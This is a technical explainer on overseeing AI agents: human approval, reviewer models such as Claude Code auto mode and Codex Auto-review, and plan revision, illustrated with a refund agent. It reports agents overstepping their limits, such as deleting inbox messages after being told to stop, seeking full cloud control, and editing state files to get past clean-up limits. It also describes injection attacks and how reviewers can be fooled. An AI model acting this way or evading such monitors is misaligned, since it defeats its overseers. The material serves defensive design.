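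Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight but have changed how they do it. It argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Users' behavior did change, but the study has little evidence that their interruptions prevent harm, which the conclusion needs. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the common reasons Anthropic listed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

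People also have to interrupt in time. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from a real inbox, despite an instruction to confirm first, and carried on when told to stop. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them. The refund agent's payments go through in less than a second, so watching it would help staff notice that it has misunderstood a customer but wouldn't let them stop the payment.

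### Reviewing finished work

Checking the result afterwards suits unreleased work, such as a code change. About half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey supervise agents this way. The reviewer can run tests and look at the whole outcome, whereas with an approval prompt they have to predict the effect.

People still miss many errors when they check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final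 answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

Larger tasks may be even harder to check. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made the results easier to check.

Reviewing refunds after they are issued can reveal patterns, such as one customer's string of small claims, though it can't bring the money back. Few teams look for such patterns, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

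### Asking only about rare, costly actions

The remaining option is to keep approval but require it much less often. Anthropic's February study sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only for those calls would ask about once every 125 calls. Claude classified the calls, looking at each one separately, so the estimate is rough and would miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

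*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every request draws on. In Turan's model, asking the reviewer more often improves oversight up to a point and then makes it worse. The model also allows for an attack in which someone floods the reviewer with requests to wear them down. A fraudster could do this to the shop by filing 50 trivial complaints before one large false claim. Turan presents these model results as a reason to run a study with people.

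The evidence from people is mixed on whether reviewing fewer actions makes them more careful. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model handled the routine actions and sent participants only ten of the 18, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among participants who saw all 18, so the shorter list didn't make them more careful. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50.

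Yan also let participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, but when they were then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 67% of them. Every attempt to read private data in the simulation went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

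### What to change in the approval step

Improving what people see may help more than sending them fewer requests. Suppose staff review 100 refund requests in a day and ten are false. If they catch 17% of false claims among the first 50 requests and 5% among the rest, as in Anthropic's experiment, they stop about one of the ten. If a rule filters out 80 safe-looking requests and the remaining 20 include eight false ones, staff who catch 17% stop one or two. If they instead catch 76%, as Hossain and colleagues' participants did with the best screen, they stop six. These rates come from very different settings, so the comparison only shows which change has more room to help.

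Hossain and colleagues added information to their approval screen in stages, with 20 people using each version.

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
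| The same facts, with the relevant events linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last step only reorganised those facts, and the groups were too small to tell whether it affected decisions. The screens at the last two stages took at least twice as long to read as the short description, and participants refused slightly more legitimate requests. Spending 33 seconds on a $400 refund is reasonable for a shop, but spending that long on every $50 refund probably isn't, which is another reason to ask for approval less often.

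Staff should also get questions they can answer better than software. Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable because a model lacks facts and preferences that nobody has given it, and because an attacker may be able to manipulate the reviewing model as well as the agent. They add that none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 relied on a model alone. That last argument has weakened, since Claude Code now leaves most of these decisions to a model by default and returns to manual approval only after repeated blocks. But the argument about missing information still holds. For the $80 kettle, the shop could ask the customer for a photograph of the damage and have staff judge it, instead of just asking staff to approve the payment.

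When the shop already knows it would refuse a request, a fixed rule such as the $500 refund cap is safer than asking a person to approve or reject it. If an automatic check blocks a smaller refund as suspicious, the reviewer should need a second person's agreement or a written reason to overrule it.

The shop should also test its own reviewers, because it can't judge how much they miss from their approval rate or their confidence. Using Anthropic's method, it can occasionally put a fake request in the queue, such as a damage claim with a photograph of a different product, and disconnect the payment. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 fakes, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If the shop also records how many requests each reviewer had already handled, it can see when their attention starts to fall and set the length of shifts accordingly. It should count wrongly refused customers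 too, because reviewers could catch every fake by rejecting everything.

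## Using a model to review tool calls

A reviewer model doesn't tire after 50 requests as people do, but it still misses some dangerous calls and blocks some harmless ones. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic released in March 2026. The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called it "a middle path" between approving every action and skipping permissions altogether, and recommended using it in isolated environments. Five months later, Anthropic made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

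### Which calls reach the reviewer

Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers:

- **Safe tools** run at once. They can read and search files but can't change anything. Calls that match a narrow rule written by the user, such as permission to run one test command, also run at once.
- **Edits inside the project** run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file.
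- **Everything else** goes to the reviewer model. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Auto mode suspends users' rules that let almost any code run, because such rules would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete. Even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that its author didn't foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends every shell command to the reviewer, though each command then has to wait for review.

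Inside a project, the reviewer checks changes to the version-control folder, shell start-up scripts and Claude Code's own settings, because these are too sensitive for unreviewed edits.

For the refund agent, `read_order` and `read_policy` are safe tools. No tool belongs in the middle tier, since version control can't reverse a payment. The refunds under $50 that the shop pays automatically are good candidates for a reviewer model, because there are too many for staff to review and the shop's fixed rules can't test whether a complaint is plausible.

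### How the reviewer decides

The reviewer works in two stages. It first answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most calls are allowed at this stage and run without further review. If a call is blocked, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before making a final decision. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the processing from the first.

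The prompt tells the reviewer to judge what a command does, regardless of how the agent runs it. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer should assess the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, they count as one action. The reviewer should also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the reviewer caught the agent trying to get a role with full control of the cloud account.

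The reviewer's rules now apply in a fixed order. The reviewer must block some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them. It blocks others by default, such as a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project. A written exception or a specific request from the user can clear a default block. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" isn't.

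One developer's written exception can override a default block that the company added. A company that wants a firm limit should therefore use a deny rule, which the harness applies before the reviewer sees the call.

### What the reviewer reads

In Claude Code, the reviewer model reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls.

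Removing the agent's prose from the reviewer's input keeps the agent's arguments from swaying the decision. The agent might write, for example, that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. Removing tool results keeps out injected instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send the agent's passwords to a web address, the reviewer sees the attempt to send them but not the file, and nothing in the user's messages justifies the attempt.

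Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on real overeager actions when it was also given the agent's prose and the tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without tool results, the reviewer can lack information it needs to judge an action. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Claude Code now fills one such gap by checking for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and giving the reviewer the result.

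The agent still reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them first. If a result looks like an attack, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, hijack the agent and lead to a call accepted by the reviewer, which hasn't read the attacker's text.

Sub-agents need extra checks because they receive the main agent's instructions as if they were a user's messages, so every task looks authorised. The reviewer checks the task before the sub-agent starts, then each action, and finally the sub-agent's whole record, in case hidden instructions hijacked it partway through. If the final check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the sub-agent's report, with a warning attached.

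This design must be changed for the refund agent because auto mode treats the user as the person with authority, and the refund agent's user is a customer who may be lying. A reviewer that took "please refund my $45" as consent would approve every false claim. The reviewer should instead treat the shop's policy as the source of authority and the customer's message as an unverified request. It also needs the order record, which the harness should fetch directly from the database.

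### What happens after a block

When a call is blocked, the agent receives a tool result with the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide.

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, a session would need about 5,000 harmless calls to reach 20 false blocks, so a short session that reaches the limit probably has some other problem. The agent may not be at fault, since Anthropic says repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the reviewer lacks context. For example, it may mistake a company's internal server for an outside address. The company can correct this by describing its trusted systems in ordinary prose.

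Nobody is available to ask during an unattended run. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so a few false alarms don't end a long job, but a persistent agent gets more attempts. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous calls and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts (1 − 0.83³) and 61% after five. Real attempts at the same goal resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but there is still good reason to keep a hard stop for unattended agents. The refund agent's harness could pass the case to staff after the third block.

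If the reviewer fails to return a usable decision, Claude Code blocks the call.

### Error rates by stage

Anthropic measured both stages in March, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tests used 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft attempts missed |
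|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous calls that the first stage had caught. It can't catch calls that the first stage missed, because it receives only the calls that the first stage flagged.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, and it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might find harder to catch too. Claude Sonnet 5 is now the default reviewer, so the current rates may differ.

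### Ten dangerous calls in 10,000

The number of mistakes also depends on how rare dangerous calls are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten of them are dangerous. Applying the March rates gives these results:

| | Dangerous calls stopped | Dangerous calls that run | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 9 | About 1 | About 850 |
| Both stages | About 8 | About 2 | About 40 |

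With both stages, the reviewer blocks about 48 calls, and only eight of them, or one in six, are dangerous. If there were one dangerous call instead of ten, fewer than one block in 40 would be correct. The reviewer blocks only one harmless call in 250, but a user who looks through the blocked calls will still find mostly false alarms and may start approving blocked calls by habit.

The second stage prevents about 810 needless interruptions but lets through roughly one more dangerous call. That is worthwhile for a coding agent working on files the user can restore, but not if the extra call deletes a company's live database. A builder can decide for each tool whether to use the second stage. For example, they could use only the first stage for the few calls that could do irreversible damage, and send whatever it blocks to a person.

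Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The later experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review that carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Mistaking vague consent for permission

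In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might accept a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push. In other cases, it took the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to cover the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

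The current rules are stricter. To give consent, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push unless the user also names the branch. Consent normally covers one action. A user can also forbid something in conversation, such as by writing "don't push", and the reviewer will block matching calls. But that instruction exists only in the conversation, so unlike a deny rule, it may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long history to save space.

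*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode on ambiguous requests. The test used 128 prompts for software operations work, written so that the goal was clear but the target, the scale or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

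Part of the problem was that the reviewer never checks edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the usual command for cleaning up old files wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. In these clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

Even among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks and don't regard the two results as contradictory. They ran their test within weeks of the launch, before Anthropic tightened several rules. But people give agents vague instructions, and a builder can't assume that the 17% will hold for users who do so often.

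The shop can avoid much of this by stating in its policy exactly what it consents to. "Refund damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery" leaves less room for interpretation than "Use your judgement with upset customers", which a reviewer model could read as permission for almost any refund.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review examines its requests to act outside it, such as reaching a blocked web address or editing a file outside the permitted folders. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the system as changing who reviews these requests without giving the agent new permissions.

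| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most calls other than reading and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, project instructions and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| What it doesn't read | The agent's prose and tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
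| Limit on blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens at the limit | The user decides, or an unattended run continues without the action | The turn stops |

The main design difference is that OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results and can also look things up, though it rarely does. This lets it check where a job number or file name came from, but an attacker's text can then reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

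Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report figures from OpenAI's own use in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

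The sandbox prevented far more interruptions than the reviewer model had to handle, without requiring any judgement. OpenAI advises companies that get too many reviews of routine actions to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those actions.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI employees had approved. It caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions and 99.3% of invented injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or altered data, the catch rate for injection attacks fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer judged some of them not serious enough to block, a judgment the team often agreed with.

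These results look better than Anthropic's 17% miss rate, but the two companies used different cases, and OpenAI's dangerous ones were synthetic. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

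### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic has since published three more results, all from work it ran or arranged. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the code project. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never received. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic hadn't received, the reviewer caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before, which suggests the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied.

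In the comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was less than half as common with auto mode. "Serious" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, but the gap held at every level of severity. However, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and the comparison will be misleading if Anthropic's safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

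The injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs also covered both companies' reviewers. No attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The test used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on July 17, 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

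The result is weak evidence about auto mode, because only about two of 2,160 attacks had succeeded against the Claude models without any reviewer, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attacks succeeded without a reviewer or sandbox, and 42 succeeded with Auto-review. OpenAI's protections therefore stopped many more attacks in this test than auto mode did, though the sandbox may explain part of the reduction. Claude Code's better overall result comes mainly from its models.

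The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic was "making big claims" about injection, which worries him more than accidental damage. Later that month, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. A system with a perfect score against a fixed set of attacks can still be vulnerable to a new attack designed for it.

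### Harm that the command doesn't show

A model that reviews only the text of a command can miss its effects, as a fixed rule can. For example, `make clean` runs whatever steps a project's build file lists under "clean". Those steps may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on such cases in October. They used 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm, and 102 in which the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. With auto mode, 14.8% of the first set ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval system. On the hidden-harm tasks, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%.

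These numbers don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which is a Claude model. The agent without approval also ran in a different harness, which may account for some of the difference.

The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, turns off network access, runs the command and records what changed. A reviewer model then reads a short report of the effects. If it approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

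With Caper in place of Claude Code's built-in reviewer, and the same agent and reviewer model, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool that also overwrote a source file. Auto mode allowed the command because it matched the user's request. Caper's report showed the overwritten file, so the reviewer blocked the command, and the agent then completed the deployment by copying the files itself.

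Showing the reviewer a command's effects worked better than making it more suspicious. Each hidden-harm task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. In the researchers' own harness, a reviewer that saw the full conversation but no report of the effects allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it allowed harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0%. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command.

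The researchers built both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, and nobody in the tests tried to deceive it. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions until later. The method also works only for effects that a snapshot can reverse, so it can't test a payment by running it first.

The refund agent's reviewer still needs information about the effect of each call. A call to `cancel_order` doesn't show that cancelling the order may refund a payment, so the harness should look up the amount in the order record and give it to the reviewer with the call.

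## Making, approving and revising a plan

Approval steps and reviewer models check one proposed call at a time. They don't determine which calls a task needs or in what order. An agent can make only permitted calls and still get a case wrong, for example by emailing the customer before the refund has gone through. A plan sets the order of the calls, and a developer, a model or both can write it.

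### Four ways to choose the next step

In a **fixed workflow**, the developer writes the sequence in code and calls the model only where the task needs language:

```
claim = model("extract order number and reason", message)
order = read_order(claim.order)
if claim.reason == "damaged" and order.age_days <= 30:
    issue_refund(order.id, order.unrefunded)
    send_email(template, order)
else:
    hand_to_staff(message, order)
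```

The model can't skip or add a step, but the code handles only the cases its developer foresaw.

**ReAct**, the loop the refund agent has used so far, chooses one step at a time:

```
history = [instructions, message]
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply has no tool call: return reply
    history = history + [reply, run(reply.tool_call)]
```

The model sees every result before it acts again, but it also rereads the whole history each time.

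In **plan-then-execute**, the model writes every step before the harness runs any of them:

```
plan = model(instructions, message)
for step in plan:
    results = results + [run(step)]
return model("write the closing message", results)
```

In this plain form, the harness carries on with the plan even if an early result makes the later steps pointless. A **revised plan** starts the same way, but the harness tests each result and asks for a new plan when a test fails:

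```
plan = model(instructions, message)
while plan has unfinished steps:
    step = next step whose dependencies are done
    result = run(step)
    if result passes the step's test: mark the step done
    else: plan = revise(message, plan, result)
return model("write the closing message", plan)
```

Here `revise` calls the model once, requests a person's approval for any new action that needs it, and stops after a set number of attempts.

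| Design | Model calls for the kettle refund | Model calls for *n* tool calls | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 1 | Set by the developer | Frequent cases with known rules |
| ReAct | 5 | *n* + 1 | Searches in which each result decides where to look next |
| Plan-then-execute | 2 | 2 | Tasks with known steps and stable tools |
| Revised plan | 2, plus 1 per revision | 2, plus 1 per revision | Mostly predictable tasks with occasional surprises |

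These counts apply when code tests the results. If a model tests them instead, the revised plan needs another call per step. Huang and Zhou also warn that planning first is slower than acting immediately when the task is simple. Most refunds for damaged goods are simple enough for the fixed workflow, so the shop could keep the agent for complaints that don't fit that workflow.

### Tests of replanning against fixed plans

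Developers often choose ReAct because they assume that an agent must see each result to choose the next step well. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, using about 3,000 questions answerable by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. One version of the agent chose each lookup after seeing the last result. The other planned all the lookups first and replanned only if a lookup failed, usually by returning nothing useful.

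The step-by-step agent draws its next action from π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁), where π is the model, *q* the question, *a* an action and *o* its result. The planning agent draws a whole plan from π(*q*). If step *k* fails, it draws a new plan from π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ). After a failure, both agents therefore have the same kind of information, and the main difference is how often they call the model.

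Accuracy differed by less than four percentage points in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The table shows a typical result and the largest gap in each direction.

| Question set and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GraphQ, Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
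| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Gemini-3-Flash did badly when working step by step, partly because it kept repeating tool calls. When the search tool returned only its top result, the step-by-step agent repeated an identical call on 66.9% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 13.9% for the planning agent. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a complete new plan pushes the model to change its approach.

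All of these tasks only read data, so a badly planned lookup only wasted tokens. The result supports planning ahead for the refund agent's research, but it doesn't show that a model should commit to a payment before seeing the order.

A full plan also needs a way to recover when a step fails. In a robot test from *AEROS* (2026), an alignment step failed 30% of the time. A plan that never changed succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, while replanning after every step succeeded in all 100 and took five planner calls instead of one. The fixed plan failed about as often as the alignment did, so replanning only after a failed alignment might have worked just as well.

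*PilotRL* (2025) compared replanning at different intervals in BabyAI, a simulated world where an agent follows instructions. Success fell by about 15% when the agent updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. PilotRL's training method updates the plan at every step, which may favour that setting. A fixed interval is also a crude way to decide when to replan, because the agent may continue for four steps after something has gone wrong.

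Designers also choose how much of the plan a revision may change. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a model write a program of tool calls and a reviewer check it while it ran. Depending on the setup, the reviewer could only let the program continue, could also edit the next call's arguments, or could also replace the rest of the program.

| Tasks completed | Continue only | May edit the next call | May replace the rest |
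|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, reviewer reasons at length | 13 | 13–14 | 15–16 |
| 20 file tasks, fast reviewer | 13 | 11–13 | 10–13 |
| 87 household tasks | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 household tasks, fast reviewer | 134 | 134 | 127 |
| 585 tasks in simulated apps | 414 | 413 | 416 |

Permission to replace the program improved results on the file tasks when the reviewer reasoned at length, but sometimes worsened them when it didn't. On the 87 household tasks, the reasoning version completed two more tasks than the "continue only" version but produced 29.7 times as much output. The "continue only" agent could also plan again after finishing a section of the program, so these figures measure only the value of interrupting a plan partway through. That value was small for most tasks, which is a reason to leave a working plan alone.

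Success rates can also hide many failed steps. *Prefix Executability* (2026) tested an agent that had a plan but chose its calls one at a time. In one set of 200 runs, 148 succeeded, but 138 of those included an invalid step. An agent can easily recover from a rejected lookup. But if the invalid step is a refund to the wrong customer, the agent may still go on to pay the right one, and the run would count as a success despite the lost money.

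### What a plan should record

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and edits files under a user's supervision. Each step in its plans has a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. People find such a list easy to read and edit. A plan written as a program could express loops and conditions, but most users would find it harder to follow.

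However, the harness can't detect a failed step from a list of titles. Nowaczyk recommends treating an adopted plan as a contract, with conditions that must hold before, during and after each action. Huang and Zhou represent a plan as a graph, so that the harness can look up which steps depend on others. A small table for the kettle refund can hold both the conditions and the dependencies.

| Step | Depends on | Expected result | Done when | Approval |
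|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read order 4417 | Nothing | $80 kettle, delivered within 30 days, no earlier refund | The record matches this customer | No |
| 2. Read the refund policy | Nothing | Full refund for damaged goods | The result contains the rule on damage | No |
| 3. Refund $80 | 1 and 2 | The payment service accepts | The payment service lists $80 against order 4417 | Staff |
| 4. Email the customer | 3 | The mail service accepts | The sent email gives the amount refunded | No |

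The first two steps don't depend on each other, so the harness can run them at the same time. The email depends on the refund, so it can't go out before the refund is made.

Each step of a plan should contain only one action. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a model put two currency exchanges into one step. The agent turned each step into a single call, so it made only one of the exchanges, and the task failed whenever nobody corrected the plan. A harness could catch many such faults by rejecting any step that names more than one call.

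### When to revise the plan

Nowaczyk borrows from older research on software agents the rule that an agent should keep to its plan until a named event gives it reason to reconsider. Reconsidering constantly makes an agent switch back and forth between approaches. Letting the model decide when to reconsider may not work either. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) reports that models told to plan only when necessary often either always planned or never did. Newer models may be better at this, but code can detect most of the events that should prompt an agent to reconsider.

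A failed step is the most obvious reason to revise a plan, although the agent should retry first if the fault is temporary. The customer may also change the request, for example by asking for a replacement kettle after the agent has planned a refund. The harness should then stop before the next action with an outside effect and have the model make a new plan from the new request.

An agent should also stop and reconsider when it has used up its budget of time, money or model calls. In Mozannar and colleagues' tests on live websites, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and failed ones 237, so a run that has taken twice the usual time is more likely to fail. Another ambitious plan would only use up more resources, so the revised plan should usually be short and hand the case to staff with a list of what the agent has already done.

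A result that contradicts an assumption is the hardest event to detect, because the call itself succeeds. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted faults in 400 simulated tasks. Some tools returned an error and others a plausible but wrong value. Some faults went away on a second try, but others required the agent to find another tool or, if there was none, stop cleanly.

| Share of tasks completed | No fault | Permanent error message | Permanent wrong value |
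|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 27.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt about tool failures | 76.3% | 39.5% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 30.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt about tool failures | 68.8% | 42.5% | 34.0% |

The extra prompt is worth including, since it lowered these models' scores by at most a few points on tasks without faults. Even with the prompt, at least two in three tasks with a permanent wrong value failed. An agent that replans only after an error, like the one in Otani and colleagues' experiment, would have no reason to replan in these cases. The harness can compare the result of a successful call with the "expected result" column, but this catches a wrong value only if somebody wrote down an expectation that the value breaks.

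### An order that was already partly refunded

Suppose the harness runs the first step of the kettle plan, and the record for order 4417 shows a $35 refund from two days earlier. The call succeeded, but the plan was based on the order having no earlier refund. The harness pauses the $80 refund and prompts the model to revise the plan.

The revised plan keeps both reading steps because their results are still valid. The next step depends on the reason code for the earlier $35 refund. If the code is "damaged item", the policy entitles the customer to the remaining $45. If it is "late delivery", the policy doesn't settle whether the shop owes $45 or the full $80, and the shop can't refund more than the customer paid. The agent should hand that case to staff.

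In the first case, the new plan refunds $45 and sends an email that mentions both payments. This refund would bring the total refunded on the order to $80, above the $50 limit for automatic payment, so a staff member has to approve it. An earlier approval of the original $80 wouldn't apply to the new plan.

The other designs handle the earlier refund less reliably. The fixed workflow would refund the remaining $45 without checking what the $35 was for, unless its developer had added that check. A ReAct agent would have the earlier refund in its history and might adjust, but it wouldn't have to. An agent with an unrevised plan would propose refunding the full $80, and the harness would reject the call for exceeding the amount left on the order.

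### Getting a plan approved

A person can approve a plan before any step runs. The harness should first check the plan against the tool limits, so that nobody spends time reviewing a plan that exceeds them, such as one with a $600 refund. In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept it. The harness should store the accepted version and compare each later tool call with it.

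A revised plan needs approval again if it adds an action that requires approval, changes the amount or recipient of such an action, or removes a check. It also needs approval if a fact the reviewer relied on has changed. An extra lookup or a retry of a failed read doesn't need approval. Magentic-UI asks the user to approve every new plan, and three of the 12 people who tried it found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves. A harness could apply a change the user requested and show what is different, asking again only if the new plan goes beyond the request.

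The best evidence on how well people review plans comes from a study by He and colleagues, in which 248 participants supervised a GPT-3.5 agent through six simulated tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it ran, some could do both and some neither. Three of the six initial plans had faults.

Participants mostly trusted the plans, sound or not. Their trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases when the initial plan was sound, but in only 3% to 27% when it was faulty. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so people do engage with plans, but engaging with a plausible plan isn't enough to find a fault in it.

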